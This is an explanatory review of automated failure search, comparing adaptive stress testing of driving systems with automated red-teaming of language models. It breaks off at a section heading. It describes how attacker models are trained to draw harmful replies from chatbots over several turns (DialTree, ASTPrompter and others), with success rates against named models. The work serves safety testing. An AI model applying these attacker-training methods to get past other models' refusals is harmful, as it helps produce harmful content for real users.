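# Lessons from Failure Search in Automated Driving for Automated Red-Teaming of Language Models

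## How engineers search for failures in driving systems and language models

Automated failure search uses a program to look for inputs that make another system misbehave. In driving, engineers run the car's software in a simulator and let an algorithm vary the traffic, the weather and the sensor noise until something goes wrong. Similarly, developers of large language models use a program, often a second language model, to write messages to the model and keep the ones that draw a bad reply. They call this automated red-teaming, after the security practice in which a "red team" plays the enemy. The driving work is older. It grew out of aviation and has a set of definitions that fit language models fairly well.

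### Why test drives miss rare failures

An automated driving system works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw signals. Perception software turns these signals into a list of nearby objects, such as a cyclist or a parked van, each with a position and a speed. Planning software predicts how the listed objects will move and picks a path, and control software converts the path into steering and braking. Some newer systems merge several of these stages into one neural network, but the division still helps in thinking about faults. For example, if perception misses a pedestrian, a planner with no faults of its own can still drive the car straight at them, because the list is the planner's only information about the street.

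Most perception errors do no harm. For example, a detector can miss someone standing on the pavement for half a second without consequence. A miss causes harm only when the person is in the road and the detector has too little time to recover. These cases are rare, so test driving is a poor way to find them.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far automated cars must drive to demonstrate their safety. Let R be the probability that a car drives one mile without failing. Then n miles without a failure give confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ that the car is at least that reliable, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would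 need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

Fleets have grown a good deal since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's lower bound. Over that distance its cars had 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. So mileage does work for events common enough to count. (For Waymo, at least. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, or IIHS, notes that other operators publish little or no mileage and that no national rule obliges them to.)

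Road driving works much less well for finding a single perception fault. If some combination of light and clothing defeats a detector once in 300 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have had about a 40% chance of never encountering it in all the miles it has driven. The fleet also accumulated those miles over six years and presumably many software releases, while RAND's formula assumes one system with a fixed failure rate. Any encounter with the combination would also happen on a public road, with a real pedestrian.

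### Testing a black box

Simulation lets engineers search for the rare combinations of conditions that cause failures instead of waiting for them to occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem with a few symbols.

M is the system under test, in this case the driving software. It operates in an environment E, which includes the road and everyone else on it. The search program acts as an adversary that perturbs the environment through disturbances x, such as a pedestrian's path, a burst of sensor noise, or a change in the weather. Driving unfolds over time, so x is usually a sequence with one disturbance per time step. The simulator turns x into a sequence of states, s = f(x). The system and the environment model stay fixed, so the adversary can change only x.

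The safety property ψ is a statement that some bad event never happens, for example that the car never touches a pedestrian. A run s satisfies the property if s ∈ ψ, and a disturbance x causes a failure if it produces a run f(x) ∉ ψ. One such x is enough to refute the property, which makes safety properties suitable targets for a search.

The search also uses p(x), the probability of each disturbance x in the real environment. Engineers build this distribution from expert judgement or recorded data. The adversary can choose any x, including very improbable ones, and p(x) measures how improbable they are.

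Corso and colleagues call a system a black box when its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The tester feeds in an input and observes the output. A system can therefore be a black box even to the people who own its code. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, can handle small neural networks by analysing their weights, but it generally doesn't scale to networks with millions or billions of parameters. A proof can establish that no failure exists, whereas a black-box search that finds no failures only raises confidence that there are none. An overview of these methods from the Stanford AI Lab lists how much it raises confidence as an open question.

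Trying disturbances at random would take very long when failures are rare, so most methods use a cost function c(x) to guide the search. It measures how close a run came to failing, and is often the miss distance. If one pedestrian path leaves two metres between the car and the person, and a small variation leaves one and a half, the search continues from the variation. A run counts as a failure once c(x) drops below a set threshold.

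### Three tasks

An engineer might want three different things from all this, and Corso and colleagues give each a name and a formula. Falsification finds any disturbance that breaks the property:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Most-likely failure analysis finds the failing disturbance with the highest probability:

maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Failure probability estimation asks how often the system fails when disturbances arrive as they do in the real environment:

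P(fail) = E[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ], with x drawn from p

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value E is the long-run share of failing runs.

Falsification, most-likely failure analysis and failure probability estimation can give very different answers for the same system. Suppose that in a simulated street exactly three disturbances lead to a collision: a pedestrian crosses with the low sun behind them (probability 0.001), someone runs out from behind a van in heavy rain (0.00001), or a pedestrian turns back twice in thick fog (0.000001). Falsification succeeds if it returns any of them, and guiding the search by miss distance does not make it favor the low-sun crossing over the fog case. Most-likely failure analysis returns the low-sun crossing. Failure probability estimation returns the sum, 0.001011, or about one run in 989.

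These answers would lead the engineer to different repairs. Repairing the fog failure lowers the failure probability from 0.001011 to 0.00101, a reduction of about 0.1%. Repairing the low-sun failure lowers it to 0.000011, a reduction by a factor of about ninety. An engineer who has only a falsifier's output can't tell whether they are about to make the small improvement or the large one.

Knowing the most likely failure doesn't settle the total either. Add 5,000 further failing disturbances to the street, each with probability 0.000001. The low-sun crossing is still the most likely failure, at 0.001, but the failure probability is now 0.006011. (With continuous disturbances p(x) becomes a density and the sum an integral. The point stands.)

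*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the main reason to go beyond falsification, the search for any failure: in many domains, such a search can almost always find one. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driving software could avoid the crash. A falsifier that returns this collision has met its specification, but the engineers learn nothing from it. The paper therefore searches for the most likely path to a failure, and treats the choice of disturbances as a sequence of decisions that a reinforcement learning algorithm can improve with practice.

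Failure probability estimation is the most informative of the three. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) points out that it also accomplishes the other two, since the estimate requires a whole distribution of failures, which provides both an example and the likeliest case. The paper applies it to a neural network that detects runways in camera images. The disturbance had only two components, the angle of the aircraft's approach and its distance from the runway. The simulator rendered the matching image, and a missed runway counted as a failure. This problem is easier than a busy junction, which has more dimensions and lacks a usable model like the one for how aircraft approach runways. Falsification is much less demanding because it can stop at the first failure and doesn't need p(x).

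### The red-teaming loop

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teaming as a controlled practice in which developers simulate malicious scenarios to uncover a language model's weaknesses. It frames automated red-teaming as a search with a space of candidate prompts, a goal, and an operation for moving from one candidate to the next.

The basic loop comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). An attacker, which is a language model, writes test messages. The target, which is the model under test, answers them. A judge, in this case a classifier, reads each message and answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. In the paper's main experiment, the target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the attacker came from the same underlying model, and a smaller model judged whether replies were offensive.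 The attacker wrote half a million questions, and the chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

Perez and colleagues then used the judge's verdicts to improve the attacker. They added successful questions to its prompt as examples, trained it on those questions, or used the judge's score as the reward for reinforcement learning. The most aggressive version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time.

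Researchers usually report such results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Lin and colleagues note that studies use different judges. Some check for stock refusal phrases and others use a language model to classify the reply, so two studies with the same ASR may not have measured the same thing. The rate also depends heavily on the attacker, as the figures of 3.7% and 40% for the same chatbot show. Neither figure is the chance that an ordinary user will get an offensive reply.

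The survey's notation applies to language models with one adjustment. M is the target model and whatever surrounds it in the test, x is a message or a series of messages, ψ is a property such as, for example, that no reply is offensive, and the judge decides whether a run violates ψ. The adjustment concerns randomness. In the driving formulation, f is a fixed function and x includes all the chance events. A language model normally samples its words at random, so the same message can fail on one attempt and pass on the next. *Learning diverse attacks* handles this by scoring a prompt on the probability that the judge will label a sampled reply toxic.

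That paper, *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), defines the goal of red-teaming as identifying prompts that elicit toxic responses. This is falsification, and most automated red-teaming has the same aim. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formulates the objective as finding a set of prompts that maximises a weighted sum of the judge's scores over six threat categories, subject to a limit on the number of prompts and minimum requirements for diversity and coverage. The objective has no term for how often anyone would send such a prompt. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the method found 47 validated vulnerabilities, while human experts with the same query budget found 12. That is a strong result for falsification, but it doesn't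 show how often these failures would occur in ordinary use.

Some methods favour natural-looking prompts, though mostly for reasons other than how often such prompts occur. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) uses the software-testing terms "system under test" and "oracle", and evolves rephrasings of seed prompts to produce more toxic replies. Human raters confirmed that its prompts read like ordinary human messages. *Learning diverse attacks* aims for natural prompts because simple filters catch unnatural ones. The clearest exception is *ASTPrompter* (2024), which uses Lee and colleagues' adaptive stress testing. It trains an attacker to find failures through text that is probable under a language model, so it comes close to most-likely failure analysis.

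### From aircraft to cars, and from questions to agents

The methods used to test driving systems come from control engineering and aviation. By about 2010, control engineers were using optimisation to falsify formal specifications. Adaptive stress testing began with a 2015 paper by Lee and colleagues on airborne collision avoidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing ACAS X, the successor to the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes in simulated encounters of two and three aircraft, searched for the most likely near mid-air collisions and reported their findings to the developers. In 2018, Koren and colleagues applied the method to autonomous cars using deep reinforcement learning, and O'Kelly and colleagues applied rare-event simulation to testing them. A survey by Corso and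 colleagues brought these methods together, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification and failure probability estimation within one framework.

Language model testers first wrote test cases by hand. Perez and colleagues automated the writing in February 2022, but manual testing continued. Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They found that larger models were harder to attack if trained on human feedback, while the other model types they tested showed no such trend. More automated attackers appeared from 2023 on. Some used a language model to rewrite failed prompts, some evolved prompts with genetic algorithms, and some used the target's own gradients to choose individual words or characters. Attacks over several turns of conversation followed.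 *AMT-X* (2026) organises such conversations into phases and ties its evaluation to a checklist, and *RedPhys* (2026) is a platform for red-teaming physical-world models and agents. Both cite Perez and colleagues' 2022 paper.

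## Searching step by step: traffic scenarios and multi-turn conversations

A pedestrian crosses a road in a series of small movements, and a user talks to a chatbot in a series of messages. Adaptive stress testing (AST) builds such a sequence one step at a time, choosing each step based on what has happened so far, rather than fixing the whole sequence in advance. Many newer methods for attacking language models work the same way, and some also use the same mathematics.

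### The decision process

AST treats the search as a Markov decision process, the standard model for a series of choices. At each step, an agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. Reinforcement learning solves such problems by trial and error. The agent runs through the process many times and learns to favor the actions that led to a high total reward.

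In AST the agent is the adversary. As Lee and colleagues define it, the state s is everything in the simulator at a given moment, including the system under test. The action is the disturbance x for the next time step, and the transition is whatever the simulator computes from s and x. A run ends when a failure occurs or time runs out. The adversary looks for the sequence that maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in a failure

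This is most-likely failure analysis written out over time. The reward has three parts:

- R_E, a bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d, where d is the miss distance, if the run ends without one
- log p(x | s), the log-likelihood of the disturbance, at every other step

The logarithm is there because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The sum of the logs is the log of the product, so a higher total means a more probable sequence.

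The bonus for a failure has to be large. Suppose one path ends in a collision and has probability 0.001, which gives a log-likelihood of −6.9. Another path has probability 0.5, a log-likelihood of −0.7, and misses the pedestrian by half a metre, which subtracts another 0.5. With no bonus, the collision scores −6.9 and the near miss −1.2, so the adversary would choose the near miss. With a bonus of 100, the collision scores 93.1, and the adversary uses likelihood only to choose between collisions. The bonus is the same for every failure, whether the car barely touches the pedestrian or hits them at full speed.

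A tester who has no measure of miss distance can use a large fixed penalty instead, but Lee and colleagues report that a suitable distance measure can greatly speed up the search.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) write in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the search gives the engineer a failure to repair and an upper limit on how likely any other single failure can be. They also warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can get stuck on a local optimum. If it gets stuck, the upper limit no longer holds.

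Many simulators don't expose their state. Lee and colleagues received the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X as a compiled program with hidden internal memory, so they let the adversary choose only the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the list of seeds chosen so far can serve as the state.

They searched over these seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences it has tried. At each branching point, the algorithm balances following the branch with the best average reward against exploring branches it has rarely visited. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds and uses the total reward to update the branches it followed. Because the number of possible seeds is practically unlimited, the algorithm would never try the same branch twice if it added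 a new one on every visit. It therefore adds branches at a point only as its visits to that point accumulate.

A variant called differential AST runs two simulators in parallel and looks for likely failures of the system under test that a baseline system avoids. This suits regression testing, where engineers want to know what a new version has made worse. Language model developers have the same need whenever they replace a model.

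### A pedestrian at a crossing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, first presented in 2018, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied AST to driving, using a deliberately simple scene. One car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty two-lane road. Its driving program treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead and keeps a safe distance, so the car stops at the crossing. The program ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road.

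At each time step the adversary sets six numbers per pedestrian. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road. The other four are errors in the position and velocity that the car's sensors report. The adversary can cause a collision through the pedestrian's behaviour, faulty perception, or both. The model of the environment is a normal distribution centred on zero for all six numbers, so in the most likely case the pedestrian keeps a constant velocity and the sensors make no error.

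The reward follows Lee and colleagues' scheme with different numbers. A collision gives a reward of 0. A run that ends without a collision receives a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. Every other step subtracts log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the disturbance is from the average given the usual spread of each variable, and is used in place of the log-likelihood. Among runs that end in a collision, those with a total reward closer to zero are more likely.

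The paper compared Monte Carlo tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the current state as input and outputs the next disturbance. Both methods found collisions from all three starting positions. The distances in the table are measured from the centre of the car's lane.

| Start | Simulator steps: tree search | Simulator steps: neural network | Reward: tree search | Tree search, sensor noise set to zero | Reward: neural network |
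|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, 2 m and 5 m away on opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The 4-metre case is the most useful of the three. The pedestrian keeps walking and steps into the road, and the car detects the pedestrian too late. The reward of −1.7 means that almost nothing unusual had to happen to cause the crash. Koren and colleagues blame the car and suggest that it should watch people beyond the kerb. In the other two cases the pedestrian veers towards the car, so the designers learn little from the crashes.

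The neural network found collisions that were more likely than tree search's every time, but how much less computation it needed is less clear. The paper reports that it needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but in the 4-metre case the figure is 43%. The tree search counts are also the average for a single run multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search run in the 4-metre case took about 18,500 steps to reach a collision, far fewer than the network's 800,000. For the harder starts, the network still needed fewer steps than a single tree search run, by a factor of about 6 with one pedestrian and 16 with two.

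The two methods also had different information and control. The network received positions and velocities and set each of the six numbers directly. Tree search chose seeds, and each seed fixed all the numbers at once, so it couldn't remove the sensor noise without also changing the walk. Setting the noise to zero afterwards reduces tree search's deficit in the 2-metre case from 69 points to 9, so much of the network's advantage there came from finer control over the disturbances.

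A follow-up, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019), replaced the earlier network, which needed the simulator's state, with one that uses a memory of its own past actions. It also divided the possible starting conditions into 32 regions. Starting from the centres of these regions, tree search found a collision in 21 cases and the older network in 29, although tree search's collisions were more likely on average (−193 against −230). A single network trained across the whole range of starting conditions performed best. It found collisions in all 32 regions, with an average of −134, when it could sample starts within each region, and in 25 when it started from the exact centres.

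Tree search is convenient for one scenario in a closed simulator, while a learned adversary is worth training when it can reuse what it learns across many related scenarios. Attacks on language models usually fit the second case, because testers want one attacker that can pursue hundreds of different goals.

### The same process in a conversation

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, model multi-turn red-teaming as a Markov decision process. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the attacker's next message. The target model then samples a reply, and the next state is the conversation with the message and reply added. The transition probability is the product of the probabilities that the target assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of its reply.

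| Element | Pedestrian crossing | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and velocities | All messages so far |
| Adversary's action | Accelerations and sensor errors for one time step | The next user message |
| Transition | The simulator computes the next positions | The model samples a reply |
| Failure | Collision | A reply that the judge rates as harmful |
| Distance to failure | Metres between car and pedestrian | The judge's score, if it has degrees |
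| Likelihood | How people walk and how sensors err | How often users write such a message |

The analogy between traffic scenarios and conversations fits less well for the transition from one state to the next. Koren and Kochenderfer state that an adaptive stress testing (AST) adversary must control all the randomness in the simulation, so that the same actions always lead to the same result. A red-teamer controls only the user's messages, while the target still samples its replies at random.

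This makes "the most likely failure" ambiguous. Suppose 1% of conversations contain message A, which draws a harmful reply once in a thousand attempts, and 0.1% contain message B, which draws a harmful reply half the time. A search that accepts any harmful reply and ranks messages by how common they are will return A, but B causes fifty times as many harmful replies (0.0005 per conversation against 0.00001).

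A developer who runs the model can work around this by fixing the sampling seed and treating it as one more disturbance, much as Lee and colleagues did with the aircraft simulator. An outside tester usually can't set the seed and has to send the same message repeatedly. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sends identical prompts many times, treats each reply as an independent trial and estimates the share that fail.

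Conversations also differ from traffic scenarios in their state. In the crossing experiment, the network needed only four numbers per pedestrian, and two runs that arrive at the same positions and velocities have the same future. A conversation's state can't be summarized this way. It is the entire text, so the attacker almost never visits the same state twice. The aircraft simulator's state is also identified only by its history, but in a conversation the tester can read that history. Small changes also have less predictable effects in a conversation, where changing one word can turn an answer into a refusal, while a slightly faster pedestrian just ends up in a slightly different place.

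Testers also have to decide whether the target sees the state, which here is the conversation so far. Belaire and colleagues note that some earlier studies showed the target only the latest message. They ran eight attack methods both ways, with five turns per conversation. When Llama-3.1-8B could read the whole conversation, the success rate of one older method, WildTeaming, fell from 65.0% to 10.3%, and that of their own attacker fell from 75.2% to 62.5%. Against GPT-5.4-mini, their attacker did better when the target saw the history, succeeding 41.0% of the time compared with 35.0% without it. Success rates measured on a target without memory are therefore a poor guide to how well the same attacks would work on a chatbot that remembers the conversation.

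### Training an attacker over several turns

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) combines tree search and reinforcement learning, the two solvers that Koren and colleagues treated as alternatives. Its method, DialTree, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker on branching conversations of up to five turns. At every turn the attacker writes four alternative messages, and the target answers each one. The program then discards branches that are malformed or off topic and caps the number it keeps.

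A classifier then gives each finished conversation a reward of 1 if any reply was harmful and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares conversations that pursue the same goal and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. In a smaller version of the experiment, growing a tree rather than sampling separate conversations raised the success rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points.

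The attacker trained against only one small target, Llama-3.2-1B. It then succeeded on 81.5% of goals on average across twelve other models, including 71% on Claude 4 Sonnet, where no earlier method in the comparison exceeded 26%. GPT-4o was the judge for these figures, and only its top harm score counted as a success. The share of conversations with a harmful reply rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, then levelled off.

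When Guo and colleagues lengthened the conversations to seven turns, though, the success rate fell slightly. They suspect the late reward is the cause. A single 0 or 1 at the end carries little information about which of the seven messages helped. Driving has the same difficulty in principle, since a collision also comes at the end of the run. But the driving search has two signals that DialTree lacks: the final distance, which is used to score runs without a collision, and the likelihood term, which gives some feedback at every step.

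In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether each turn mattered. They deleted one earlier exchange at a time from finished conversations, kept the final message fixed and let the target answer it again. In successful attacks, the new reply was still harmful after 52.9% of deletions and safe after the other 47.1%. In failed attacks, 94.1% of deletions did not change the outcome. An algorithm that rewards every turn of a successful conversation equally therefore reinforces many redundant messages.

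These percentages need some caution because the target's replies are random. A fresh reply can be safe by luck even if the deleted exchange was irrelevant, so part of the 47.1% is probably noise. Still, the correction seems to work. He and colleagues credited each turn by how much deleting it lowered the harm score, and in failed conversations they penalised turns that departed from the pattern of successful ones. Their attack success rate was about 25% higher than that of the strongest earlier method based on reinforcement learning.

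One could also score each turn separately. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) reward each message for the harm in the reply, so a message that is refused gets almost no reward, whatever happens later. This gives the attacker plenty of feedback but could undervalue preparation, since He and colleagues found that successful attacks typically open with harmless messages and turn harmful only later. Bullwinkel and colleagues partly allow for this with a second reward, which rates how the messages build on one another. *MJ* (2026) credits each turn with both its immediate and its future effect, which is closer to what a decision process requires.

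Some evidence suggests that extra turns matter less against newer models. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four attacks succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second. In the other conversations, the models settled into refusal over later rounds. But the sample is tiny, with one conversation per pairing of goal and model, and the attacker had trained only on single messages. In longer preliminary runs, it drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. Belaire and colleagues, who trained their attacker on whole conversations, report the opposite pattern for GPT-5.4-mini. With the history visible, successful attacks took an average of 4.68 turns out of a possible five. The benefit of extra turns seems to depend heavily on whether the attacker has learned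 to use them.

### ASTPrompter

Unlike these attackers, *ASTPrompter* searches for likely failures. It works on text continuation, not chat. The text opens with a harmless Reddit comment. The attacker then adds a passage and the target (which the paper calls the defender) continues from there, three times in a row. The attacker tries to steer the target into unsafe text using passages to which the target itself assigns high probability.

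Let s be the text so far, a the attacker's passage and s′ the target's continuation. The reward is

R = α U(s′) + ζ U(a, s′) + γ log p_target(a | s) / length(a)

U is the probability that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, assigns to the label "unsafe". The term α U(s′) rewards an unsafe continuation from the target. The term ζ U(a, s′) scores that continuation together with the attacker's passage, since two harmless passages can become unsafe in combination. The last term is the average log-probability per token that the target assigns to the attacker's passage. This average is the negative of the log perplexity, so a passage with lower perplexity gets a higher reward. The weights α, ζ and γ set how much each term counts.

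The reward differs from the one in Lee and colleagues' AST, which puts failure first and uses likelihood to choose between failures. Here, the weights trade off likelihood against how unsafe the result is, so a probable passage with a mildly unsafe result can score higher than an improbable one with a very unsafe result.

The likelihood term is also an average, where AST uses a sum. Two passages with the same log perplexity of 3.67 score the same on this term even if one has 20 tokens and the other 40, although the longer one is about 10³² times less probable as a whole. Averaging keeps the attacker from favoring very short passages, but the method then finds text that is probable word by word rather than the most likely failing input.

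Training relies on preferences. From a given text the attacker writes two alternative passages, the target continues both, and the reward decides which is better. Each result becomes the starting point for another pair, so three turns yield one, two and then four pairs, seven in all. The attacker then learns from the pairs through identity preference optimisation (IPO), which minimises

(h − 1/(2β))²

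where h measures how much more the attacker favours the better passage over the worse one than the original model did. The constant β was 0.01, which makes the target value of h 50. Because h has a fixed target, the attacker has no reason to keep widening the gap, and this limits how far it drifts from ordinary language. After each round of training the process starts again with fresh passages, so the attacker keeps learning from its own current behaviour.

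This avoids the delayed reward because each pair is judged immediately, but it also means that a passage gets no credit for setting up a failure two turns later. The training is therefore mostly not sequential, even though the set-up is.

In the main experiment both attacker and target started as Llama-3.1 8B. The target stayed fixed.

| Source of the passages | Mean log perplexity | Target's text unsafe | Combined text unsafe |
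|---|---|---|---|
| *ASTPrompter* (γ = 0.25) | 3.67 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Llama fine-tuned on a set of prompts known to elicit toxic text | 3.53 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 4.42 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Human-written provocations | 4.28 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Untuned Llama | 3.07 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The attacker made the target produce unsafe text about five times as often as the best baseline, the fine-tuned model, did. The paper's abstract pairs this result with the claim that the inputs are 2.1 times more likely, but that figure fits the comparison with AdvPrompter (per token, e^(4.415 − 3.667) ≈ 2.1). The fine-tuned model's passages were slightly more probable than those of *ASTPrompter*. All the figures come from a single training run.

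The paper also trained attackers from Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and TinyLlama and tried every attacker on every target. Success depended mainly on the attacker and hardly on the target. The Mistral attacker reached a mean unsafeness between 0.66 and 0.76 against all four targets, the Llama and Qwen attackors stayed between 0.20 and 0.25, and the TinyLlama attacker never exceeded 0.07. The paper presents this as successful transfer. It could also mean that a model without safety training continues in the direction of the preceding text, in which case the scores measure how strongly each attacker pushes toward unsafe text and are weak evidence of a particular target's weaknesses.

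Lowering γ makes the attacker elicit more unsafe text but write less probable (higher-perplexity) passages, and raising it does the reverse. Yet among the passages of any one method, the more probable ones succeeded more often. These findings are compatible because the first compares attackers trained with different values of γ, while the second compares passages from the same attacker. The paper concludes that the reward needs a separate term for likelihood, because an attacker trained only to elicit unsafe text comes to write less probable text.

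In a small test of whether the passages also help with repair, training GPT-2, an old model with no safety measures, to avoid such passages lowered the mean unsafeness of its replies to the TinyLlama attacker from 0.160 to 0.076.

### Likelihood under the target model

*ASTPrompter* assumes that a passage is likely to occur in use if the target assigns it a high probability. In driving, the equivalent probability comes from a model of pedestrians and sensors that is separate from the car. Using the target's own probabilities is a bit like using the driving software's predictions to estimate how pedestrians are likely to move. If those predictions are wrong, the search will inherit the error and rank the failures it causes as improbable.

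The premise holds exactly only when the target model writes all the text itself, because its probability for a passage is then the actual probability that the passage appears. The premise is also somewhat reasonable for a model fresh from pre-training, which has learned to predict large amounts of human writing. When people write half of the conversation, the relevant probability is how often they write a given message, and the target's probability is only a proxy for that.

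The paper's own numbers suggest that log perplexity is a rough measure of what users would write. Human-written provocations had a mean log perplexity of 4.28, against 3.07 for text from the untuned model, so the target found the human text about 3.3 times less probable per token. The human writers were trying to provoke a chatbot, and ordinary users might score differently. The measure also changes with the target, even though users don't write differently when a company swaps models. Passages from the Mistral attacker had a log perplexity of 3.23 under Llama and 2.22 under Qwen. Different ways of splitting text into tokens may explain part of that gap.

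The objection doesn't apply to the paper's two other reasons for preferring probable passages. Probable passages get past filters that block high-perplexity text, and they may make better negative examples for training. Both reasons depend on the probability a model assigns to a passage, so a model is the right tool for measuring it.

Another limit is that the main experiments targeted models that had only been pre-trained, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. This was deliberate, because the aim was to improve safety during pre-training, and the paper leaves models trained to follow instructions to future work. The 39.0% therefore applies to raw text predictors and can't serve as an estimate for a deployed assistant.

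A closer equivalent of AST would keep the reward and replace p_target(a | s) with the probability that a user writes a after the conversation s, estimated from real usage data. The attackers trained on chat models don't have this term either. Guo and colleagues penalise their attacker for moving away from its initial model, but that model had already been trained on 397 red-teaming conversations. Belaire and colleagues subtract the harmfulness of the attacker's own message from the reward, which favours messages that look innocent, even if users would rarely send them.

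## What the search may change: scenario parameters, text and tool inputs

In the pedestrian crossing experiment, the adversary could change six numbers per pedestrian at each time step, while DialTree's attacker could write any message. A search space is the set of inputs a search can try, and the testers choose it before the search begins. This choice matters at least as much as the algorithm, because no algorithm can find a failure outside the space.

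A realistic search space contains only scenarios that could occur where the system will operate, and it includes the failures that matter. These requirements can conflict, because narrow ranges exclude impossible scenarios but can also exclude rare real ones. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a similar conflict as the central challenge in generating dangerous traffic, where scenarios must expose failures and still be physically plausible.

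### How driving engineers bound the search

Engineers usually get from a description to a search space by way of three kinds of scenario, which *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car cutting in while another vehicle occupies the left lane. A logical scenario picks out the variables ψᵢ that matter and gives each one a range:

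LS = { (ψᵢ, [aᵢ, bᵢ]) }

For the cut-in, the variables might be the gap between the cars (5 to 40 metres) and the other car's speed (10 to 30 metres per second). Choosing one value from each range gives a concrete scenario that the simulator can run. The search space is a box with one side per variable. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a falsifier draws 30 points from each such box, favouring regions that have already produced failures. It found rule violations in most scenarios for both driving programs tested.

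The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as parameters are added. *AgentDrive* (2026) uses seven axes, including the type of scenario, driver behaviour, weather and traffic density. Even five options per axis would give 78,125 combinations. *MoDitector* (2025) calls testing every combination impractical and varies only the weather and the paths of other vehicles.

A range can also contain scenarios in which no car could avoid a crash. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 7.8 metres to stop, so it will hit a pedestrian who steps out 5 metres ahead, unless it can swerve. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call failing such a test a false rejection, and argue that many published test methods produce false rejections. They propose first checking, from the car's maximum braking and acceleration,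 that a safe manoeuvre exists.

Traffic law can also limit the search. Li and colleagues' normal test conditions assume that everyone else on the road obeys the rules. This makes blame easy to assign but excludes drivers who run red lights, whom an automated car will certainly meet. Corso and colleagues describe a softer option that penalizes the search when other drivers break the law. The search can still include these drivers, but does so only when the importance of the failure outweighs the penalty.

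Testers need to try the middle of each parameter's range as well as the hardest corner of the box. Testing only the hardest corner is enough if passing a hard test implies passing the easier ones, a property that Li and colleagues call rationality. They tested eight open autopilots and found that most lacked either this property or a related one about reproducible behaviour. Language-model agents can behave just as unevenly. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly accurate when the environment teleported it every 10 steps and did worse at some intermediate frequencies.

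### Narrowing the search with a perception analyser

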